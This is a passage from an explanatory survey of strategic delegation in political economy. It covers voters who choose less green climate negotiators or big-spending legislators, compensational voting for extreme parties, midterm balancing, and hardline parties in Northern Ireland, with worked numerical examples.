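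According to Arvaniti and Habla, emissions in Buchholz and colleagues' extreme case are unlimited even without bargaining. This suggests that bargaining does harm in that model only when pollution is less than fully global.

### When voters are strategic without an agreement

In other models, voters choose less green politicians even when governments do not negotiate. Siqueira (2003), in *International externalities, strategic interaction, and domestic politics*, studies countries that independently tax a polluting good. Delegating the choice of tax can leave voters with a worse outcome than the one the median voter would prefer without delegation. But if pollution flows only one way, such as from an upstream country to a downstream one, voters have no strategic reason to choose a politician whose preferences differ from their own.

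The worked example lacks this distortion because each unit of pollution does the same harm. In *Strategic Delegation and International Permit Markets*, Habla and Winkler (2016) assume instead that each further unit does more harm than the last, so if one country pollutes more, the other has more reason to cut back. Voters can therefore shift some of the work of cutting pollution abroad by choosing a less green politician, much as the firm with an aggressive manager made its rival produce less.

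Siqueira also finds that the distortion disappears if voters expect politicians to coordinate their policies successfully. This seems to contradict Buchholz and colleagues, possibly because the two studies consider different kinds of agreement. Suppose the delegates in the worked example chose whatever was best for them combined, without any payment. If A sent a delegate with a weight of 0.4, both countries would abate less and A would get 1.82 instead of 2. A less green delegate is worth sending only if the other side has to offer something in return.

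Voters may even want politicians who are greener than themselves. Roelfsema (2007), in *Strategic delegation of environmental policy making*, shows that this can happen when voters care enough about the environment and governments do not cooperate. A longer 2004 version sets out the model and also covers cooperation. In the model, two countries have one firm each, both firms sell the same good in a third country, and production pollutes only the place where it happens. Each government taxes or subsidises its own firm.

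A greener politician raises the tax, so the home firm produces less and the foreign firm produces more. If the foreign politician also cares about pollution, she raises her own tax in response, and the home country gets cleaner air and loses less of the market. If the foreign politician cares mainly about profits, she cuts her tax instead, so voters at home do better with someone less green.

The table shows the tax on each unit of output, with subsidies as negative numbers. "Faithful" means that politicians share the median voter's concern for the environment.

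| Median voter's weight on pollution | No cooperation, faithful | No cooperation, strategic | Cooperation, faithful | Cooperation, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.14 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When governments cooperate, they choose the taxes that maximise the two politicians' combined satisfaction. These taxes can differ between countries, so a less green politician wins a lower tax for the home firm. Voters who give pollution a weight of up to 2 therefore choose a politician who gives it no weight. If these voters' weight is above 4/3, taxes are lower with cooperation than without it.

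This reversal follows the rule for strategic complements, under which voters choose a greener politician when the other country will match her. But the reversal depends on pollution staying local. Habla and Winkler note that it does not hold for greenhouse gases, which do the same harm wherever a country emits them.

### Side payments and unequal countries

Side payments can help countries reach agreements by letting those that gain most compensate the others, but they also give voters more to gain from choosing a reluctant delegate. Harstad (2008), in *Do Side Payments Help?*, finds that delegates approve too few joint projects as a result. Payments do more harm than good if the parties are similar and the typical project is valuable but its value is uncertain. If the parties differ a lot, one of them may refuse to take part without a payment.

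The two countries in the worked example are identical, so they do not need payments. If they could not make any, they would send delegates with a weight of 0.6 instead of 4/7, and each would get 1.68 instead of 1.63. A less green delegate would still be useful, because the other side would have to take on more of the abatement to get a deal.

Payments cause more trouble if B's voters value a unit of abatement at 1 but A's value it at only 0.5. The table shows what each country's voters would get.

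| | A's voters | B's voters |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Agreement between faithful delegates | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| Agreement between strategically chosen delegates | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Country A's voters choose a delegate who cares about the environment only about a fifth as much as they do, and country B pays so much for that delegate's consent that it would do better to stay out of the talks. Arvaniti and Habla show that when two countries have the same abatement costs, both gain from such talks only if the less concerned country values abatement at least three-quarters as much as the other does, or less than three-tenths as much. In the second case, its voters would like a delegate who welcomes pollution, but the model doesn't allow delegates to value abatement negatively, which limits how much the voters can extract from the other country.

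An international carbon market lets countries trade the right to emit. Economists usually recommend one most strongly when some countries can cut emissions much more cheaply than others. Arvaniti and Habla find that such differences can make the market unattractive, because the country that can cut emissions cheaply sends a less green delegate to secure a larger payment. For realistic combinations of costs and benefits, they think a treaty with fixed, non-tradable national limits is more promising.

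*Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* shows that, without payments, voters in one of two unequal countries may elect a government greener than the median voter, while voters in the other elect a less green one. The agreement still produces more abatement than no cooperation would.

When governments cooperate on any public good, they take account of the benefits to each other, but their voters elect politicians who care less about the good. Loeper (2017) argues in *Cross-border externalities and cooperation among representative democracies* that which effect is larger depends only on the shape of the demand curve, meaning how the amount people want changes with the good's cost. Cooperation increases provision if the curve bends more sharply than one where a 1 per cent rise in cost always reduces demand by 1 per cent. If the curve is a straight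 line, cooperation would reduce provision.

This result does not depend on the countries' size, their bargaining power or the strength of the spillovers in Loeper's model, but differences between countries matter a great deal in Arvaniti and Habla's. Arvaniti and Habla assume that abatement becomes more expensive as a country does more of it, which they consider realistic for climate change. It would then be wasteful for one country to do all the abatement, whereas one country might provide all of a public good with constant costs.

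### Linked carbon markets

Governments can also link their carbon markets without bargaining over how much to emit. Each government issues permits to its own firms, which can trade them across the border. A government that issues more permits than its firms need earns money from the sale, so voters have another reason to choose a less green politician.

Habla and Winkler illustrate this with numbers loosely based on China and the European Union. If the politicians who issue the permits share the preferences of those who chose them, both sides gain from linking their permit markets. If voters or governments choose these politicians strategically, the EU loses from linking.

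| Who issues the permits | China, separate markets | China, linked markets | EU, separate markets | EU, linked markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful politicians | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Strategically chosen politicians | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

With separate markets, China chooses a politician with a weight of 0.91 and the EU chooses one with a weight of 0.97. With linked markets, these weights fall to 0 and 0.86. Linking would cut total emissions from 1.77 to 1.70 if the politicians were faithful. When China and the EU choose them strategically, linking leaves emissions at 1.78, so the EU refuses to link.

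Habla and Winkler suggest this may help explain why so few governments had linked their markets by 2016. California and Québec did so in 2014, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had joined the EU's scheme. But their estimates of how much each side would pay to avoid climate damage are rough, and if China's concern were close enough to the EU's, linking would fail even with faithful politicians.

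### Modest treaties and ratification

Some treaties require members to take account of only part of the harm they do to each other, to encourage more countries to join. In Spycher and Winkler (2022), *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements*, voters in member countries respond by choosing greener delegates.

In the worked example, suppose a treaty without payments makes each country abate as if both delegates cared half as much as they do. With faithful delegates, each country would abate 1 unit, the same as without a treaty. If each country sends a delegate with a weight of 2, each abates 2 units and gets a payoff of 2, the best result for both. A greener delegate helps here because the treaty makes the other country abate more as well.

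Choosing green delegates can defeat the purpose of a modest treaty. If voters decide whether to join before they choose a delegate, they know that green delegates will make the treaty as demanding as an ambitious one, so it attracts no more members than the ambitious treaty would. If the delegates decide whether to join, every country joins a sufficiently modest treaty, because it requires little by the standards of very green delegates. The treaty then achieves the level of abatement that is ideal by the voters' standards.

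In Spycher and Winkler's model, a fixed rule determines what members do, so delegates do not bargain over the terms. To make the rule enforceable, Spycher and Winkler propose a permit market with refunds that gives each member a reason to follow it. If delegates to a treaty bargained over each country's share instead, voters would again have a reason to send less green delegates.

Ratification at home can limit how far voters or governments go in choosing less green negotiators. Arvaniti and Habla cite a 2009 model by Graziosi in which adding a ratification stage reduces strategic delegation. The effect depends on what happens if the deal is rejected. In the worked example, B's voters get 1.19 from the deal with A's less green delegate. If both countries' voters set policy themselves after a rejection, B's voters would get 1.5, so they would reject the deal. If A's delegate remained in charge,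 they would get only 0.90 after a rejection, so they would ratify it.

However, theory suggests that requiring ratification by a legislature that can only accept or reject a treaty does not increase countries' contributions to a global public good. Countries may contribute more if their government instead has to win an election.

### Do voters choose climate negotiators this way?

There is very little field evidence that voters or states choose negotiators who are less green than themselves. Economists who study models of this choice mostly offer anecdotes about appointments. Arvaniti and Habla suggest that two of President Trump's nominees for environmental posts, one of them a coal lobbyist, signalled a commitment to business-friendly policy. Habla and Winkler give the example of Miguel Arias Cañete, a centre-right politician with family ties to the oil industry, who became the EU's climate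 commissioner in 2014. But leaders may appoint such people because they share their views, and voters did not choose any of these three.

Field studies support the premise that it matters whom voters elect. *Greener Governments* (Leinaweaver and Thomson, 2015) finds that the environmental positions of governing parties help explain why some governments have greener policies than others. Voters therefore have a reason to care about a candidate's views, whether they are thinking about foreign governments or only about policy at home.

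Roelfsema cites several cases of countries or states protecting the environment without an agreement. For example, Norway greatly reduced its emissions of ozone-damaging chemicals before the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required it. Such cases are consistent with voters choosing greener politicians when governments act alone, but the same would have happened if voters simply cared about the environment.

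Elections can also change how politicians already in office behave, which is separate from strategic delegation, which concerns how voters choose politicians. *Elections and Political Polarisation* (Spycher, 2024) reviews two studies of politicians in office. Cazals and Sauquet (2015) found that governments often delay ratifying costly environmental treaties until after an election. List and Sturm (2006) found that American governors in green states adopt less environmentally friendly policies when they are not seeking re-election, while those in less green states do the opposite.

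Spycher offers another explanation for weak climate treaties. In her model, a government negotiates a treaty before an election, and the winner decides whether to ratify it. A green party will ratify most treaties that a less green government negotiates, because it prefers them to no treaty. A less green party will ratify a green government's treaty only if the two parties have fairly close positions. A green government therefore has to moderate its demands, while a less green government faces less pressure to change its own. Spycher cites the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which Vice President Al Gore helped to negotiate and President George W. Bush later declined to ratify. In this model, treaties can be weak even if nobody chooses a negotiator to extract concessions.

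A direct test would compare which politician the same voters prefer with and without treaty talks. In the worked example, they prefer a faithful politician if there are no talks and one with a weight of 4/7 if there are talks. Experimenters have put elected delegates into climate games in the laboratory. To run the test outside the laboratory, researchers would need an election in which voters learned unexpectedly that the winner would, or would not, negotiate a treaty.

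## Electing big spenders to win a share of a common budget

A country that sends a reluctant negotiator to treaty talks can make other countries pay for its consent. In a national legislature, other districts usually pay anyway, because national taxes fund many projects that mostly benefit one district. Voters may therefore gain by electing a representative who wants more spending than they do.

The residents of a district would not spend 100 of their own money on a bridge worth 40 to them. If the cost is split equally among ten districts through national taxes, they pay only 10 and gain 30, while the other nine districts lose 10 each. If all ten districts get such a bridge, each pays 100 for something worth 40.

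In 1981, Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen used this logic to make a general prediction, known as the "law of 1/n", that spending should rise with the number of representatives. The reason is that a district gets the full benefit of its own projects but pays only a fraction of the cost (Höhmann 2017). The prediction is about how representatives behave once elected, and it can hold even if they want exactly what their voters want. Later economists asked whom voters would choose to elect.

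### Two districts with one budget

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, compare local governments that pay for their own spending with a central legislature of locally elected members. They argue that sharing the cost of local spending creates a conflict of interest between districts in the legislature. This conflict can affect elections.

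Two equal districts each pay half of all public spending. A voter whose district receives spending of *g* gets a benefit of *t* ln *g*, where *t* measures how much the voter values spending. One more unit is worth *t*/*g*, which falls as spending rises. Every voter has a *t* of 10. If each district paid for its own spending, its voters would want to spend 10, because beyond that, another unit would be worth less than it cost.

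The legislature has one member from each of two districts and chooses the budget that gives the members the largest combined surplus. It counts the cost to both districts, so it spends 10 in a district whose member has a *t* of 10, and 20 in a district whose member has a *t* of 20. A district gets more spending by electing a member with a higher *t*, and its voters pay only half the cost. Voters with a *t* of 10 gain from more spending until another unit is worth only half its cost to them, which happens when spending reaches 20. Voters therefore elect a member whose *t* is twice their own.

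The table shows each district's benefit minus its taxes, with A's first.

| | B's member has a *t* of 10 | B's member has a *t* of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A's member has a *t* of 10 | 13.0, 13.0 | 8.0, 15.0 |
| A's member has a *t* of 20 | 15.0, 8.0 | 10.0, 10.0 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both districts elect big spenders. With *N* districts, voters pay only 1/*N* of the cost, so they elect someone who values spending *N* times as much as they do. If there are five districts, voters with a *t* of 10 want a member with a *t* of 50. When every district elects one, each district's net benefit falls from 13.0 to −10.9. In practice, voters may not find a candidate that extreme.

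Whether voters elect big spenders depends on how the legislature makes decisions. If each member set the spending in their own district, a member with a *t* of 10 would choose 20, since the district pays only half. Voters would then do best with someone who shares their tastes. The same is true if a random draw gave one member control of the whole budget, because their member's tastes would matter only when she was in charge. Voters gain from electing a big spender when the legislature takes account of what each project costs everyone else, so a more cooperative legislature can give them more reason to choose someone who wants to spend more than they do.

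### Spending that benefits both districts

The distortion shrinks if spending in one district also benefits the other. Suppose voters still have a *t* of 10 but put some weight on the other district's spending and correspondingly less on their own. A keener member now raises spending in both places, so voters gain less at the other district's expense.

| Weight on the other district's spending | *t* of the members elected to the shared legislature | Net benefit with a shared budget | Net benefit with separate budgets |
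|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| One-quarter | 12.5 | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| One-half | 10 | 13.0 | 11.1 |

When voters care equally about spending in both districts, they elect representatives who share their preferences. Separate budgets also give voters no reason to elect anyone unlike themselves, but they lead to too little spending rather than too much, because each district ignores the benefit to its neighbour. A shared budget therefore suits projects whose benefits spread widely, such as a motorway between the districts, better than it suits local parks.

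This result requires the districts to have similar tastes. If voters in one have a *t* of 5, voters in the other have a *t* of 10, and both care equally about all spending, the first district elects someone who wants no spending and the second elects someone with a *t* of 20. The legislature settles on 10 in each district, which is exactly what the second district wants. A legislature can be far more divided than the country, even over something that benefits everyone.

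### A free-spending representative and a thrifty president

Voters who elect big spenders locally may also want a president who restrains spending. Chari, Jones and Marimon (1997), in *The Economics of Split-Ticket Voting in Representative Democracies*, use this idea to explain why Americans often vote for one party's candidate for president and another's for Congress. In their model, everyone pays the same taxes, but the benefits of spending are concentrated locally. A voter therefore wants a representative who can help increase spending at home and a president who can help limit it everywhere else.

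In the two-district example, suppose a president could cap spending in each district. Every voter would want a cap of 10, which would raise their net benefit from 10.0 to 13.0. They would still lose nothing by electing a local member who wanted 20. Chari and colleagues find that, in a system with a president, overall spending is too high only if the president's powers are limited. It is also too high in a parliamentary system, where voters do not elect a separate president who could restrain it.

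The argument assumes that the president cares about the country as a whole. *Presidential Pork* models a president who may prefer spending in some districts to spending in others. A stronger veto still reduces local spending, but by less if the president favours some districts.

An experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon offers some support for the idea that people choose differently when one leader decides for everyone. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, groups elected someone to decide how much members would contribute to a shared good. The groups provided the good in full, mainly because they elected public-spirited leaders and replaced those who did not require everyone to contribute fully. In some cases, however, a bare majority exploited the others' contributions.

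### When the voting rule favours reluctance

Harstad writes that in Chari and colleagues' model, voters elect a free-spending representative to improve their district's chance of joining the winning coalition. Schelling's argument favours a reluctant representative instead. In Harstad's model, which type is more useful depends on how many votes a project needs.

In this example, five districts each value a project at 10 after paying for it. The members who form the required majority tax each remaining district 20 and divide the gains so that each of them is equally satisfied, judged by their own values. Whoever forms the coalition picks the members who value the project most, because they need the least compensation. Four districts have members who value the project at 10, as their voters do. The table shows what voters in the fifth district can expect from three choices of member.

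| Votes needed | Reluctant member (values the project at 8) | Faithful member (10) | Keen member (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | −10 | 10 | 22 |
| 4 of 5 | −10 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 5 of 5 | 11.6 | 10 | 8.4 |

With a bare majority, the coalition leaves out the reluctant member and taxes her district, while the keen member is certain of a place. If four votes are needed, the coalition has only one district to exploit and must share the proceeds among more members, so a place in it is worth less. Under unanimity, nobody can be left out, so the reluctant member receives 1.6 for her vote and the keen one pays 1.6.

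The switch is less abrupt in Harstad's model because the districts' values change after the election. A keen member improves a district's chance of joining the coalition but doesn't guarantee it a place, and voters weigh that better chance against the payment a reluctant member could win. As the required majority rises, voters gradually shift from keen members to reluctant ones. They also lean towards reluctant members when the coalition can take little from the districts it leaves out, when whoever forms the coalition keeps most of the gains, or when coalitions are so stable that a keen member has little chance of getting into one.

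Voters' choice of representatives affects which voting rule is best. If members shared their voters' tastes, unanimity would be ideal, because the legislature would approve a project only if its total benefits exceeded its total costs. But unanimity leads voters to elect members who reject worthwhile projects. Requiring fewer votes reduces this bias but lets the majority ignore costs to the minority. Under the best rule in Harstad's model, members are still somewhat less keen on projects than their voters are, which offsets the majority's tendency to approve too many.

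Harstad thinks the European Union fits the theory. The Council, where national ministers usually decide by unanimity or a large majority, has a reputation for favoring the status quo more than the Commission and the Parliament, which use simple majorities. But this does not show that anyone chose ministers for their reluctance. Ministers also run departments at home and may resist European projects because they would lose power or money.

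### Local projects, national goods and taxes

Voters may also want to influence how a legislature divides a fixed budget between local projects, often called pork, and a public good that benefits every district. In *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman, 2007), whoever proposes the budget can win the votes of members who badly want the public good by funding a modest amount of it, and keep more money for projects in their own district. A legislature whose members care more about the public good may therefore provide less of it.

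*Strategic delegation in a legislative bargaining model with pork and public goods* (Christiansen, 2013) adds elections to this model. When voters' taste for local projects is not too strong, they have a strategic incentive to elect members who will direct more money to the public good. The number of members who favour the public good is then usually at least as large as the number of districts that do. In these cases, a larger legislature spends a larger fraction of the budget on the public good. A common budget is therefore not enough to make voters want a member devoted to local projects. Voters have that incentive in the shared-cost example because a keener member can increase total spending, whereas Christiansen's legislature divides a fixed amount.

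Voters can have a similar reason to choose a biased government even when countries do not share a budget. In *The Politics of 1992*, Persson and Tabellini (1990) study the effects of the European single market, due to be completed in 1992. As capital becomes more mobile, countries compete for it by lowering their taxes. Voters partly offset the fall in taxes by electing a government more willing to tax.

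A bias towards higher taxes could help if governments behave like the two firms that competed on price, because a government committed to a higher tax would lead its rival to raise its tax too. The voters' response never fully cancels the effect of competition in Persson and Tabellini's model of capital taxes, but it can do so in their model of labour taxes, where trade changes the distribution of earnings.

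### Do voters choose big spenders?

Ticket-splitting is evidence of what voters choose, but it reveals little about why. Chari and colleagues point out that Americans often approve of their own representative while disliking Congress as a whole. This pattern would be expected if each district elected a big spender and resented the other districts' big spenders. But voters may also split their tickets to balance a president against a legislature on left-right policy, or because they like a particular candidate. To support the theory, researchers would have to show that the winning local candidates want more spending than their voters do.

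*Divided We Vote* looks at election results in the American states over 30 years. Voters were more likely to divide power between the parties after spending rose relative to tax revenue, and more likely to give it all to one party after incomes or employment worsened. The first finding suggests that voters use divided government to restrain spending. However, they may have been punishing the party in charge, and party control does not show whether individual members favor more spending than their districts do.

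Most other studies test whether legislatures with more members spend more. *Legislative organization and government spending* (2001) compared democratic countries and found that legislature size mattered for spending in both single-chamber and two-chamber systems. *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending*, a later meta-analysis of thirty articles, found no robust effect in either direction. It found moderate support for the law of 1/n in single-chamber legislatures and upper houses, but studies that followed the same places over time, or compared places on either side of a cut-off, tended to find that larger legislatures spent less.

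Even a clear increase in spending would not show that voters had elected biased members. In the two-district example, faithful members who each set their own district's budget spend 20, the same amount big spenders spend when they bargain over a joint budget. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare members' tastes with their voters'.

Federal transfers provide stronger evidence that representation brings in money. Wyoming and California each have two US senators, although California has 66 times as many people. In *Representation and Regional Redistribution in Federations*, Dragu and Rodden (2010) compared each province's seats per head with its grants per head, using several decades of data from nine federations, including the United States, Brazil, Germany and Australia. In one estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in seats went with an increase of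 0.35 standard deviations in grants, after controlling for a province's population, income, area and previous grants. The relationship was large in every country except Spain, which had the weakest regional representation.

The University of Illinois' *A Problem with Democracy* (2011) reports that, other things being equal, the most overrepresented provinces can expect more than twice as much funding per head as the most underrepresented ones. In some South American cases, the ratio was five to one.

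Overrepresented provinces might receive more for other reasons, such as the cost of providing services to a scattered population. Dragu and Rodden's comparison helps separate these explanations from the effect of representation, because some federations overrepresent rural areas while others overrepresent cities, and some favour rich provinces while others favour poor ones. They also review studies of sudden changes in representation. After a 1962 Supreme Court decision led American states to redraw unequal districts, money shifted away from counties that had been overrepresented. Small new members of the European Union began to receive disproportionate transfers only after they had taken full part in negotiating a multi-year budget.

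In Japan, a candidate who narrowly loses a district can still enter parliament through a party list, which gives the district a second representative. Yuan (2014) uses cases where getting a second representative was close to random and finds that it raised municipal spending by 1.8 per cent on average. Like the studies of federations, this shows what a district gains from having more representatives. But a second representative could bring in money even if both wanted the same level of spending as their voters, so the result does not show that a district would gain by electing someone keener on spending than its voters are, or that voters try to do so.

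Dragu and Rodden's data also cast some doubt on the idea that coalitions seek out the cheapest partners. In Harstad's model, voters elect keen members because coalitions do this. In Dragu and Rodden's own model, poor provinces are cheap partners because they lose less from a national tax that funds grants. If five provinces have incomes of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the richest can tax all 20, give the two poorest 2 and 3 for their votes, and keep 15. With equal representation, poor provinces should therefore receive more. But once Dragu and Rodden account for representation, they find no significant relationship between a province's income and its grants.

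Some evidence concerns only how members of Congress act after an election. Brueckner finds that where production takes place helps determine their support for federal programmes, even when the programme provides a national good. Members may support such spending because it raises incomes at home, whatever their own preferences, so voters may not need to elect someone who personally favours it.

Survey experiments come closer to measuring what voters want. *Importance of Breaking Even* asked respondents to judge a local legislator who had supported a road project, and separately varied the project's return to the respondent's district and to the whole city. This can show whether voters reward a legislator for bringing money home at everyone else's expense. But voters who do may still prefer a legislator with tastes like their own, who would also support the road because the rest of the city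 was paying for most of it.

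## Voting for parties more extreme than oneself to offset others

A voter can gain from an extreme representative even if that representative never refuses a deal. Suppose two bodies have equal influence on policy, which ends up halfway between their positions. On a left-right scale from 0 to 10, a voter at 6 chooses one body's delegate, and the other body is at 4. If she sends a delegate who shares her views, policy is 5, but if she sends one at 8, policy is 6, which is what she wants. This is *compensational voting*, in which people vote for a party more extreme than themselves because other parties will dilute its influence on policy.

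Compensational voting benefits the voter even if nobody else changes their behaviour, so it is not strategic delegation in the strict sense. The other body stays at 4 and need not know anything about the delegate, who makes no threats and blocks nothing. In hard bargaining, by contrast, a hawk helps only if the other side knows about her and gives way. A compensational voter does not risk the collapse of talks, but she has to accept the delegate's position of 8 on anything the delegate decides alone.

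The other side can do the same. If voters at 4 choose the other body, they will offset a delegate at 8 by sending one at 0. The voters at 6 would then need a delegate at 12, but the scale ends at 10, so they send one at 10. Policy is then 5, the same as if each group had sent a delegate who shared its views, but the delegates are 10 points apart instead of 2.

### How much voters compensate

*When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties* (Kedar, 2005) argues that voters compensate more where parties have to share power. In Britain, the winning party usually governs alone, so people can vote for the party closest to them and expect it to carry out its policies. In the Netherlands, voters know that any party they choose will have to compromise.

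In Kedar's model, a voter cares both about how close a party is to her and about its effect on policy. To judge the effect, she imagines what policy would be if the party did not exist and the others kept their positions and relative strength. Her score for the party is

−*β*(*v* − *p*)² + (1 − *β*)[(*v* − *P*₀)² − (*v* − *P*)²],

where *v* is her position, *p* is the party's, *P* is actual policy and *P*₀ is policy without the party. If *β* is 1, she votes for the closest party. If *β* is 0, she cares only about the party's effect on policy. Even then she does not want a party to be as extreme as possible, because it could pull policy past her own position.

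Suppose a far-left party at 1 has 20 per cent of the influence on policy, a centre-left party at 4 has 30 per cent and a right-wing party at 8 has 50 per cent. Policy is the weighted average, 5.4, but would be 6.5 without the far left and 6.0 without the centre left. A voter at 4 who cares only about policy therefore prefers the far left, although the centre left shares her views exactly. If *β* is above 0.2, she votes for the centre left instead.

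Kedar estimated *β* from election surveys in Britain (1987), Norway (1989), Canada (1997) and the Netherlands (1998), using three measures of each party's influence. A lower *β* means voters compensate more.

| Measure of influence | Netherlands | Norway | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of seats | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Share of votes | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Seats and ministries combined | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

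Dutch voters compensate more than British or Canadian voters on every measure. Parties also share power in Norway, but the difference between its voters and those in Britain and Canada is less clear. In all four countries, a model that includes compensation fits the surveys better than one in which voters consider only how close a party's positions are to their own.

Even the Dutch estimate implies a fairly small shift towards extreme parties. In the three-party example, the far left would attract everyone below 2.5 if people always voted for the closest party, everyone below 2.6 under the British estimate based on seats, and everyone below about 3.0 under the Dutch estimate. A voter at 4 would still choose the centre left under either estimate.

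The difference between countries also depends on how Kedar measured the parties' positions. She mostly used each respondent's own view of where the parties stood, but people may think a party is closer to them because they like it. She argues that this bias would understate compensational voting. But when she gave each party the average position that respondents assigned to it, which reduces the problem, the estimates no longer showed a consistent difference between countries that share power and those that do not.

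It is also hard to tell from surveys whether voters are compensating or simply prefer parties that take their side firmly, as the rival *directional* theory proposes. Either motive could lead a voter at 6 to choose a party at 8. Kedar cites several studies, including Lewis and King (2000), that found mixed evidence when they compared directional voting with voting for the closest party. She gives two reasons to believe that voters compensate. First, directional theory doesn't explain why voters would behave differently where parties share power. Second, in the Netherlands, better-educated people and those less attached to a party compensated more, whereas supporters of directional theory expect politically sophisticated voters to be less directional.

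Neither reason is conclusive, because four countries can differ in many ways and educated voters may differ from others in more than their understanding of coalitions. Kedar (2005), in *How Diffusion of Power in Parliaments Affects Voter Choice*, extended the comparison to 14 parliamentary democracies. She found that wanting a party with views like one's own and wanting to move policy lead to the same choice where power is concentrated, but to different choices where parties share power.

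A more direct test would follow the same voters as the other parties change position. If the other body in the first example moved from 4 to 7, a voter at 6 who liked firmness would stay with the party at 8, while one who was offsetting the other body would switch to a party at 5. Researchers would also need to know what voters expect. Kedar could not find surveys asking which coalition people expected, so she inferred their expectations from the election results.

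### Balancing a president

Voters may also use one branch of government to offset another. Alesina and Rosenthal developed this idea to explain why the American president's party usually loses seats in Congress at midterm elections.

Suppose the two parties are at 3 and 7, and a voter is at 5.5. Policy is halfway between the president's position and the average position in Congress. In a presidential election year, either candidate might win. If Congress is evenly split, its average is 5, so policy will be either 4 or 6. The voter expects 5 on average and votes for the right-wing party in Congress to raise it. Two years later, a right-wing president is in office and policy is 6. She now votes for the left-wing party to lower it, although neither her views nor the parties' have changed.

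*Electoral Competition into Collective Policymaking* (Bos and Judd, 2026) reports that the president's party lost seats in the House of Representatives in 20 of the last 22 midterms. Governors' parties suffer similar losses in American states, as do presidents' parties in other countries that elect the legislature separately.

Kedar's *Voting for Policy, Not Parties* extends the argument to federal countries, with Germany as the main case. German state governments sit in the upper house of the federal parliament, so voters can use state elections to restrain the chancellor. Kedar's work on moderate voters cites several studies that found that the chancellor's party systematically loses seats in later state elections. These losses persist after accounting for lower turnout in state elections, and the economy and voters' party loyalties explain only part of them.

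The losses fit the theory, but so do other explanations. Bos and Judd list several for the American case:

- a popular presidential candidate helps the party's other candidates, who lose this help at the midterm;
- different people vote at midterms;
- voters use the election to judge the president's performance;
- voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

Bos and Judd add an explanation based on the parties' choice of candidates. In their model, a moderate member of Congress limits what a president can pass. The president's party therefore has less reason to nominate moderates at the midterm than it had two years earlier, when the other party might have won the presidency. Its candidates then do worse in centrist districts. This happens even if voters choose the candidate closest to them without considering balance.

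In Bos and Judd's model, the president's party is more likely to lose seats at the midterm if the president's victory was a surprise, and the same is true if voters are balancing. If the voter at 5.5 had known that the right-wing candidate would win, she would have voted for the left in Congress straight away, so the president's party would have had fewer seats to lose. A link between surprise and losses would therefore not show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to check whether centrist voters abandon the president's party even where its candidates are as moderate as before.

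### Hardline parties in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement requires unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, to govern with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Each side can veto some legislation. At first, the relatively moderate Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) and Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) were the largest unionist and nationalist parties. In the 2003 election, the more hardline Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and Sinn Féin overtook them.

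Mitchell, Evans and O'Leary (2009) argued that the DUP and Sinn Féin had become *tribune parties*, which voters choose as the strongest champions of their community inside a shared government. Voters could want a strong champion even while their own views were becoming more moderate. In 2003, large proportions of UUP and SDLP supporters thought that their rivals, the DUP and Sinn Féin respectively, were better at standing up for their community.

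This is closer to Schelling's argument for tough negotiators than to Kedar's for extreme parties. When each side has a veto, a party can win concessions by being harder to satisfy, even if its policies are similar to its moderate rival's. Surveys suggest that the unionist parties' policies did become similar. In 1998, Protestants with strong unionist views were about twice as likely to put the DUP first as the UUP. By 2016, such views made almost no difference to the choice between the two. But Catholics with stronger nationalist views were still much more likely to vote for Sinn Féin.

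The DUP still rejected the power-sharing deal in 2003 and accepted a revised version only in 2006–2007, which complicates the tribune argument. Some voters who switched to the DUP in 2003 may have wanted to end power-sharing rather than have a stronger voice within it. Later surveys cannot easily settle the matter, because many UUP and SDLP voters who thought the rival party represented their community better in 2003 may have switched since. In 2016, only 11 per cent of UUP voters thought the DUP was better at representing Protestants, and 14 per cent of SDLP voters thought Sinn Féin was better at representing Catholics.

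Whiting and Bauchowitz (2020), in *The Myth of Power-Sharing and Polarisation*, question whether power-sharing explains the parties' behaviour. They classified 810 votes in the Northern Ireland Assembly and found that only about a fifth concerned the conflict, identity or culture. The share of the DUP's manifesto devoted to such issues fell from almost half in 1998 to 13 per cent in 2016, and Sinn Féin's from almost 40 per cent to 24 per cent. They conclude that the parties were converging and sometimes stressed identity to stand out at elections, for reasons largely independent of power-sharing. If so, hardline rhetoric may be a way to compete for votes rather than a response to voters who want a tough negotiator.

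After the 2022 election, the DUP refused to join the government because it objected to the Northern Ireland protocol, a set of post-Brexit trade rules. The Irish Times' *DUP has no mandate for hardline stance* (2023) reports on a Queen's University survey of people who had voted in that election. Among voters for the DUP, the UUP and the smaller, more hardline Traditional Unionist Voice (TUV), researchers found no firm consensus against the protocol and power-sharing. This illustrates the problem of loyalty, since a party that voters want to bargain hard for them in government may also be willing to bring the government down, even if its voters don't want that.

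The TUV's recent rise suggests that some unionists want an even harder line. The party won less than 4 per cent of first-preference votes in the Assembly elections of 2011, 2016 and 2017. Slugger O'Toole (2026), a website about Northern Irish politics, reported in June that support for the DUP had fallen to about 19 per cent, from 21.3 per cent in 2022, with many supporters moving to the TUV. By August, the TUV was polling at 12 per cent, according to the website's *The Road to Stormont 2027* (2026). These voters may want a tougher representative, or they may reject the compromises that power-sharing requires.

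### Why some models favour extremists and others moderates

When policy is an average of delegates' positions, an extreme delegate always pulls it further than a moderate one. But many legislatures vote on proposals, and an extreme proposal may fail. Theorists who model these votes disagree about whether voters should prefer extremists.

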